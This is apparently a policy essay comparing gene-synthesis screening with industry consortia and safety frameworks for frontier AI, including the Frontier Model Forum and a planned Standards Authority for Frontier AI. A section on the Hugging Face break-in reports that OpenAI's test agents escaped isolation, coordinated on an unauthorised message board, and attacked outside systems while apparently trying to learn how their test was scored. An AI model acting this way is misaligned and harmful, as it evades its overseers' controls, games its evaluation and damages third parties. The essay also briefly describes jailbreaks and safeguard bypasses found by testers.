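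Both could be right about their own time if DNA has become cheaper but expert labor has not. Tucker estimated that about 1% of the market involved pathogens' sequences. If an expert reviews one order in 100 and each review costs $100, the average cost is $1 per order, which is 0.2% of a $500 order but 2% of a $50 one. In a business that competes on price, 2% might be worth avoiding. The problem could still be real even though Gammack's company would benefit from a law that raised its less careful rivals' costs.

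The United States has been slow to require screening. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended making it compulsory, but the government chose voluntary guidelines, partly because it feared slowing research and putting American suppliers at a disadvantage. By late 2026 a new policy covered federally funded science, but Congress had not yet addressed everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A private buyer without federal funding could therefore still use a supplier that did not screen.

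A Senate bill introduced on 29 January 2026 would close most of this gap. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, as the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. California has considered a similar bill. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states would have to approve.

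The funder Sentinel Bio still treats wide coverage as a goal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers by 2030. This is more demanding than 80% of capacity, because a small supplier counts as much as a large one. The paper also sets a target of 90% of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic trials. In its launch statement, the IGSC promised common screening but no outside test of whether members did it well.

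The early start did make a law easier to write. Legislators could begin with a practice that large companies had used for years, and they had those companies' support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts that support among the reasons the idea of a law has gained momentum in Washington. Companies that already screen would lose little from a requirement and would no longer have to compete with suppliers that don't screen.

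Hopkins also argues that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, foreign suppliers might adopt it to keep their American customers. The government could then shut out suppliers that don't screen, a power the consortium has lacked since 2009.

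## Shared bodies and company practice in AI, 2016 to mid-2026

Most gene-synthesis companies were already screening orders when they agreed on a common protocol. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, the main consortium of frontier AI developers, opened in July 2023, eight weeks before any company published a safety framework. The Forum was early relative to rival developers' established practice, but each developer still works from a framework it wrote itself.

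| Date | Shared body or agreement | Company practice |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Partnership on AI | |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (beta) |
| February 2024 | US AI Safety Institute's consortium | |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
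| August 2024 | US testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | |
| December 2024 | MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate | |
| March 2025 | Forum's information-sharing agreement | Twelve companies now have frameworks |
| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of each other's models | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| May 2026 | US and UK testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI | |
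| June 2026 | Appia Foundation | |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in 2016, and universities and campaign groups soon joined. It has published advice on subjects such as documenting AI systems and labelling synthetic media, but members do not have to follow it. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The partnership published its guidance on releasing large models safely in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its policy.

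Nobody could have written today's tests for biological or hacking risk in 2016, because no model was capable enough to need them. But in the seven years before the first framework appeared, the members could have agreed on a procedure, such as who would test a dangerous model and who would see the results.

### Why the Forum did not write the frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The week before, President Biden had met seven AI companies, including these four, to seek voluntary safeguards, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). This fits the view that outside pressure leads companies to form shared bodies. But the government was asking for safeguards in general, and the founders could show they were willing to cooperate by announcing a consortium, regardless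 of what it later did.

The simplest explanation is that the Forum barely existed when the first frameworks appeared. At the launch, its founders still had to arrange a charter, funding and a board. They announced an executive director on 25 October, five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out, according to the dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. By the time Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the Forum had issued two briefs. One explained red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the other covered how to measure the computing power used in training. The Forum published its first brief on what a framework should contain in November 2024.

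Anthropic published its detailed policy only eight weeks after the Forum opened, so it was probably drafting the policy before then. The Forum's head start was therefore less than eight weeks.

The founders also asked the Forum to "identify" best practices, which it can do only once some company has them, so it follows its members' practice. To join, a company has to show a track record of safety, including its own review processes. METR published a general outline for policies like Anthropic's a week after Anthropic published its own, so other developers could copy the outline without waiting for the consortium.

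Governments then asked for separate frameworks, and at Seoul each company promised to publish its own. Nine of the twelve frameworks that existed by March 2025 came after that promise. This is the largest change in published practice so far, and the two governments that hosted the summit did more to bring it about than any consortium. The Forum had not yet drafted a common framework that companies could have promised to adopt, so the governments' pressure produced many separate ones.

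Limited funding may have mattered too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, $3 million pays for twelve people and nothing else, while INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, has about 360 people. The Forum's six board members all work for member companies, mostly in policy or public affairs, so nobody on the board is there to press for a standard the companies dislike.

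The Forum's first year counts somewhat against the case for forming early. In the five-developer example, even developers with no switching cost adopt a common practice only if at least three move together. The Forum's founders had low switching costs and a place to meet, but each made its own commitment without first making a joint one.

### What the Forum has produced

By the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports. Most describe what members already do and explain the choices that remain. For example, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) sets out several ways to define a threshold and their drawbacks. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power.

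The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) goes further towards a common structure by describing two thresholds that members use in sequence. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. The second is the standard those safeguards must meet before the developer releases a model with that capability or trains it further. For instance, a developer might find that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and then have to show that its filters reliably block such requests.

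The report leaves open whether to compare a model's danger with a fixed baseline, which guards against gradual drift, or with whatever is already available. A developer that keeps to a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. The Forum thought common industry practice might help settle the question.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, shows how much disagreement an apparent consensus can hide. It argues that all six members' frameworks contain slight variations on one core threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. It then quotes each company's wording at the time.

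| Company | Whom the model would help | What its help is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | None stated |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Publicly available research or tools |
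| Microsoft | Low-skilled people, at its highest risk level | None stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

In a hypothetical example, non-experts complete a laboratory-planning task 10% of the time with 2021 tools (OpenAI's baseline), 15% with 2023 resources (Anthropic's) and 25% with everything public today (Amazon's). With a new model they succeed 30% of the time, which is three times OpenAI's baseline, twice Anthropic's and 1.2 times Amazon's. If "significant" help means at least doubling the success rate, the model crosses the threshold for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Amazon. Once models of that strength are public, Amazon's baseline rises to 30%, and the next model would have to reach 60% to count.

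The companies also rank similar dangers differently. Microsoft rates a model "critical", its top level, if it gives a low-skilled person substantial help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI rates a model that helps novices create known threats "high", one level below "critical". It reserves "critical" for models that help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or that can complete the whole process without human help.

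The Forum acknowledges most of these gaps. It says that members have not defined "significant", which may make it hard to compare companies reliably, and that the right baseline is still an open question. Its list of publications to July 2026 includes no later brief devoted to settling either question.

### Whether members changed anything because of the Forum

In its annual report, the Forum says it has "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". But its technical report from six months earlier traces the frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023. The claim is more plausible for members that wrote theirs later. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and published frameworks in February 2025, three months after the Forum's brief on what a framework should contain. However, both had also made promises at Seoul and could read the three frameworks that already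 existed.

Members' frameworks mention the Forum mainly as a place to send information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic committed to share information about worrying chemical and biological capabilities with organisations such as the Forum and government institutes, and that Amazon said it would exchange threat patterns through the Forum. Members could not have had these practices without a shared body.

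The formal arrangement for doing this took twenty months. Information-sharing was one of the Forum's founding tasks, but members signed an agreement only in March 2025, after a year in which their experts and lawyers worked out its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

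- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats to steal or tamper with models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says this "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, but names no company that changed a safeguard. Some of this omission is unavoidable, because describing a fix could reveal the weakness. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve either research or an attack. If members now follow the same guidance in answering such requests, that would be a real change in practice, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

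Members have good reason to share jailbreaks, because a company that learns of one from a rival can protect its own product and gives up little by sending one back. The chemical companies in Responsible Care similarly reduced accidents, which hurt them, more than pollution, which mostly hurt others. Sharing may still be narrower than members want. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage it. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's director gave trusted channels for sharing information outside the industry as his reason for joining (Meserole, 2026).

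The best public example of a shared test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. SecureBio, a nonprofit, built the test and made it available to developers' safety teams. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023, supported the work. Anthropic and xAI have both reported results on the test, though xAI is not a Forum member.

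Here several rivals use the same test, which a shared effort funded. But adopting it was easy because each company could add it to its existing tests without dropping any. Each company still decides for itself what score would be alarming.

### MLCommons, the US consortium and Appia

MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for comparing the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in twelve categories, from violent crime to advice on weapons. This is close to the common measurement that advocates of forming shared bodies early favour. But AILuminate grades the answers a model gives to ordinary users, while developers' safety frameworks cover what a model could do for a determined attacker, so a developer can take part without changing the thresholds in its framework.

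The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, launched a consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. The Forum was a founding member and later commented on the government's draft guidance about misuse of powerful models. A consortium that large can collect advice, but its size makes it hard to tell whether it led any one developer to change its practice.

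The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, announced Appia much later, on 17 June 2026. Appia will turn international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check. A supplier that meets the criteria can pass the evidence on to its customers. For example, a bank that builds a loan-approval tool on an OpenAI model would reuse OpenAI's evidence about the model and have only the part it built assessed.

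Appia's thirteen initial members included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or xAI. Unlike the Forum, Appia also includes customers, such as Mastercard and Siemens, and an AI insurance company, Armilla AI. Armilla's head said common criteria would make AI systems easier to insure. If customers and insurers began to ask for Appia's evidence, developers would have a commercial reason to supply it.

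OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said Appia could help "translate emerging frontier AI practices into open specifications". Those specifications would start from what the leading developers already do, which fits the view that late bodies protect their founders. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists at least eight other standards groups and consortia in which the company takes part. OpenAI could be influential in all of them without any of them changing how it decides to release a model. By mid-2026, Appia was too new to have changed anyone's practice.

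### Tests by rivals and governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

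The exercise showed that rivals can run each other's tests without a common standard, and that an outside test can reveal a habit the developer has come to accept. The companies arranged it themselves rather than through the Forum, although both were members. Neither publicly replaced any of its own tests with the other's.

Government testing has had clearer effects. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. Both companies also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says this work "led to concrete improvements in our systems". CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the company fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found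 a way around them that worked for many kinds of request.

These changes are better documented than any the Forum has reported. The companies are describing their own conduct, but their accounts are more credible because they had some reason to keep the flaws quiet. The institutes could prompt these changes because their staff tried to break the models and reported exactly what had worked, which gave the companies more specific problems to fix than an issue brief does.

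Microsoft, Google and xAI made their own testing agreements in May 2026. McCann (2026) reports in *The New Standard* that they would work with both governments' institutes on risks to national security and public safety. Microsoft and CAISI also planned common datasets, benchmarks and procedures that others could use. An institute that tests five rivals will probably develop a common method even if the rivals don't agree on one, because the same staff will compare the results. The agreements are voluntary, however. Testers can show a developer that its safeguards fail, but the agreements give them no power to stop a release or decide how much risk is acceptable.

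### How far the frameworks differ

Stelling and colleagues measured what twelve developers had promised by scoring their frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria include whether a company defines the most risk it will accept and whether outsiders check its safeguards. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% or 50% for partial treatment, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

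A company's overall score is

*S*ᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ᵢⱼ is company *i*'s score on criterion *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best treatment of every criterion from its peers:

*C* = Σ *w*ⱼ maxᵢ(*s*ᵢⱼ)

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
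| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between the last two columns is a rough measure of how scattered good practice is across companies. Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. If one gets 80% and 20% and the other gets 20% and 80%, each averages 50%, but combining the better answer on each criterion would give 80%. If both got 80% and 20%, the combined score would stay at 50% because neither would have a better answer to copy. Across the twelve frameworks the gap is 20 points, so even the highest-scoring company could improve considerably by copying its peers.

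The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because scoring involves judgement and picking the highest of twelve scores each time partly selects for generous scoring.

The gap is widest in governance. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises yearly external audits and has a management committee for AI risk. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy. OpenAI has a standing safety advisory group and a board committee that can review safety decisions. Most companies have few of these arrangements, even though banks and nuclear operators have used similar ones for decades. A shared body could recommend all of them without waiting for research.

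Risk analysis is harder, since even the combined best practices reach only 39%. No company states the risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, or sets a substantial numerical standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. A consortium would have no member's practice to copy, so the case for waiting is stronger here, although members could still share the cost of the research. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards, credits the frameworks with introducing concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and evaluation triggers.

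Some frameworks differ because companies have different ideas of what a framework is for. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while most others concentrate on catastrophes. xAI and Magic rely much more than the rest on numerical benchmarks.

The study has limits that affect how to read the 18%. It scores documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The criteria are deliberately demanding and come from an approach that some of the same researchers had proposed. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write its framework. Companies outside the leading five have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because a company can promise more when its models are unlikely to require it to follow through.

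### Signs that practice has hardened

Companies differ most clearly in their thresholds. A model can cross OpenAI's hacking threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and the biological thresholds use at least three different baselines. A company that changed its baseline would have to repeat or reinterpret its trials with human novices. The Frontier Model Forum reported in April 2025 that developers broadly agreed on the structure of a framework but still varied significantly in how they carried it out. A shared structure is easy to adopt because a company can use the same headings and keep its own tests.

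Several frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to its rivals' conduct. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Google DeepMind had none in version 2.0 of its framework but added one in version 3.0.

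Such clauses can spread one company's weakness to the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers allow 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% of jailbreak attempts to succeed, and each may loosen its limit to match the weakest rival. The first four can then move to 10% without breaking a promise. But if a shared body could hold the fifth developer to 3%, the clauses would no longer allow the other four to go above 3%.

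So far, companies have responded to new laws more by adding documents than by merging their methods. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which researchers judged more comprehensive. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory duties, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice. Companies could respond to a shared standard in the same way, each writing a third document that satisfies the standard without changing its own procedures.

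### Signs that practice can change

Companies have nonetheless revised their frameworks often, sometimes substantially. The most important revision is Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training if a model reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new policy replaced this trigger with more flexible responses, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

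GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two arguments Anthropic made. One was that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The other was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The second argument matters for any shared body. If crossing a common threshold has burdensome consequences, every member has the same reason to find that its own model falls just short, unless someone else decides.

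Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a response to more than two years' experience with the policy. The new version adds regular risk reports, some external review and recommendations for the whole industry. It has also proved easy to amend. After its release, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows a new version about every 34 days until July, whereas the first revision of the original policy came after thirteen months.

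Other companies changed their frameworks with less explanation. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised external testing of its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give qualified testers fuller versions of its publications. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded on hacking tests. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 defined one danger level for AI research as roughly doubling the pace of progress, but version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 also replaced the names of the councils that review decisions with "appropriate governance function". The revision was not entirely a loosening, since it added harmful manipulation as a new category of risk.

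Published commitments have therefore become more alike in structure since 2023, as more companies adopted capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. The promises themselves have mostly become more flexible since 2025, especially promises to stop.

Actual safeguards, by contrast, may have become stricter. Anthropic applied stronger protections against biological misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies acted because their own frameworks specify what to do when a model might have reached a dangerous level of capability. The frameworks can therefore change what a company does, so it matters more who writes them.

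Text that a company rewrites every few weeks is not firmly established. But the recent changes mostly saved the companies money or gave them more freedom to act, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept an expensive or restrictive change at a consortium's request. Anthropic publicly explained its changes by referring to competitors and its own experience. None of these revisions clearly originated in a Forum recommendation.

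### What would show that a shared body had moved them

The six companies in the Forum average 24% in the scores of Stelling and colleagues, and the other six average 14%. Membership may not explain this gap, because the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work, and its two highest scorers, Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote their first frameworks before it had published any advice on the subject. Without those two, the members' average falls to 19%. The other four members are all very large companies with more lawyers and policy staff than Magic or Cohere, which could account for the remaining five-point gap with non-members.

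A better test would follow the same companies over time and check whether members improved faster than non-members on the subjects the Forum had covered. This is possible because the researchers kept their method fixed so that they could score later versions. The comparison might miss part of the effect, because the Forum publishes most of its advice and non-members can use it too. The evidence for an effect would be stronger if members improved on those subjects but not on others.

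The strongest evidence that the Forum changed company practice would be a burdensome change that a company attributed to it. The baseline for biological risk is a good place to look for one. Suppose the Forum chose 2023 resources as the common baseline. OpenAI would have to give up its comparison with 2021, and Amazon its comparison with whatever is public today. The new baseline would be stricter for Amazon. If Amazon adopted it, cited the Forum's decision and then added safeguards to a model that would have passed under the old rule, the change would be hard to explain without the Forum.

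Even then, one would have to check what else had happened that month, because a new law or a demand from a government customer could have produced the same result. Anthropic's published changelog helps because it dates each revision. Stelling and colleagues argue that logs that also give reasons would help outsiders distinguish revisions that reflect learning from those that weaken commitments. A consortium could, with little effort, require such logs from its members before asking any of them to change a threshold.

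## The attempt of 2026: the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but in 2026 they began planning a second consortium with a larger role. The initial plan, in July, was for an industry body under federal oversight. By late September, the plan was for the companies to run it on their own, and no launch had been confirmed by early December.

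### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published the original plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Under the plan, a standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that reached certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The body would encourage the developer of any such model to publish technical details, guard against intruders, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research.

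Developers would also let the body review these models up to 30 days before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the method had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to the passage SiliconANGLE quotes. Fortune (2026) reported that government agencies and laboratories would help where the work touched on national security. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

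Starting with voluntary reviews partly answers the argument for waiting, because nobody would depend on the tests until the body had some experience with them. But the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. A developer that expects to fail has reason to argue that the method is not ready, so it matters who decides whether it is ready.

The Straits Times reported that Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expert staff and computing power for large tests. These would cost far more than the Forum's $3 million a year. He was encouraged by his talks with the Trump administration and hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

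Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a more powerful body: a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it began work. Under Hassabis's plan, developers could refuse a review during the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the agency Amodei proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration.

Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has more time to argue for the plan, but he no longer runs the organisation whose practices it would change.

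### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack happened just before Hassabis's proposal but became public just after it, so it probably did not prompt the plan.

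OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. It was supposed to have isolated them, but METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The July incidents also involved Australian and Canadian government computer systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

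The break-in strengthened the argument for a shared body, because one developer's mistake had harmed a company that had no say in the test. But the proposed review shortly before release would have come too late, since the agents did the damage during an internal test. A common rule on isolating dangerous tests would have been more useful.

In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. The suit cites the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

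### From a White House order to a private plan

The White House drafted an executive order to create a regulator modelled on FINRA, with government and industry sharing the work. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order stalled because it lacked enough support inside the administration. In a Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since their opposition may have influenced officials.

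The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If that consensus has to include Meta, which opposes regulation, Meta can block it by refusing to agree. By contrast, American nuclear operators already had a regulator when they founded their institute in 1979.

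The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In the essay, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported that month. The essay made the subject more urgent and more public.

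On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

These events partly support the view that companies act when outside pressure gives them more to lose by waiting. The companies kept planning after the executive order stalled, which suggests that the threat of that order was not their only motive. They also faced public alarm over the July break-in. But their later plan was weaker than the one they had started with, as one would expect if a threat of regulation had faded.

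### What the body would do

The companies tentatively plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Asianet Newsable lists four functions:

- supporting third-party evaluators that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how the voluntary promises that developers have already made should work in practice
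- setting qualifications for independent auditors of models and developers

Turning promises into testable standards could change company practice the most, because developers could no longer decide for themselves what their promises meant. Suppose a developer has promised that its safeguards will "reliably" block requests for help with biological weapons. A standard might define "reliably" as blocking at least 990 of 1,000 attempts by an approved evaluator to get past the safeguards.

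But SAFA could make its founders' promises testable without making them stricter. It could specify how to measure biological risk against each founder's existing baseline and leave the differences between those baselines in place. Outsiders would learn more about each company, but no company would have to change its threshold.

The founders appear to want leaders with influence in both parties. For chief executive, the working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Some of those under consideration had not yet been approached, according to 李.

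The possible scientific advisers know the subject well but have ties that SAFA would need to manage. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates AI models and might want SAFA to approve it as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises the government's testing centre, CAISI, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. SAFA could still use their expertise if it kept them out of decisions about those organisations.

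### What is undecided

Members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. SAFA could add staff and computing power. The objection is that SAFA's founders would be paying the body that tests their products. As a compromise, SAFA could fund tests run by CAISI or an independent evaluator.

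SAFA's membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models crossed its thresholds. SAFA would set those thresholds itself, so its founders could influence which competitors had to follow the rules.

Leaving out open-weight models might not matter much for a few months. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated in September that they trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. If that gap holds, by about May an open-weight model would match a closed model that SAFA had reviewed in January. The open-weight model's developer could then release it without a review, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

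The same estimate gives critics a reason to suspect the founders' motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many executives' fears about safety were genuine. But he also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to cheaper competitors.

The companies also need a measure of capability to decide which models to cover. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, along with other measurements, to set limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text:

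*PP* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and remains useful after models can pass a fixed set of problems. But the result depends on the text and on how each model divides it into tokens. A shared body would need a private text that no developer had used in training, and a way to adjust for differences in tokenization. Perplexity is also only indirectly related to danger, since two models with the same score could differ greatly in hacking ability after further training.

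No one has said publicly what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. That concern is reasonable given the Forum's record.

### How it compares with FINRA

FINRA's authority comes from the Maloney Act, which Congress passed in 1938. The act let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their members. FINRA's main forerunner, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered the following year.

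At first the law did not require dealers to join, but it let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm outside the association had to buy securities on the same terms as the public, which gave it a strong reason to join. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for most firms. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

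| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Voluntary at first, with compulsory reviews later | None |
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal | None at launch |
| Who has to take part | Most brokers | Eventually, any developer deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Consequence of refusal | Loss of most business | Eventually, no US release | Not set out |

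SAFA would therefore share FINRA's industry roots but lack the features that let FINRA discipline a firm. It could still attract members as the dealers' association did in its early years, by offering benefits that outsiders lacked. These might be cheaper insurance or access to large customers that bought only models SAFA's auditors had checked. Founders that arranged such benefits among themselves would have to avoid illegally shutting out competitors.

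The association's early history also shows that a body with legal power can still base its standards on what its members already do. In 1943 it adopted a guideline that a dealer's markup should normally be no more than 5%, after finding that most trades already met it. The guideline put pressure on the most expensive dealers and required little change from most of the others. SAFA might similarly begin with a minimum that its founders already meet. That could improve practice at weaker companies, but only if they had to join.

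A law giving SAFA this kind of power would be hard to pass. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

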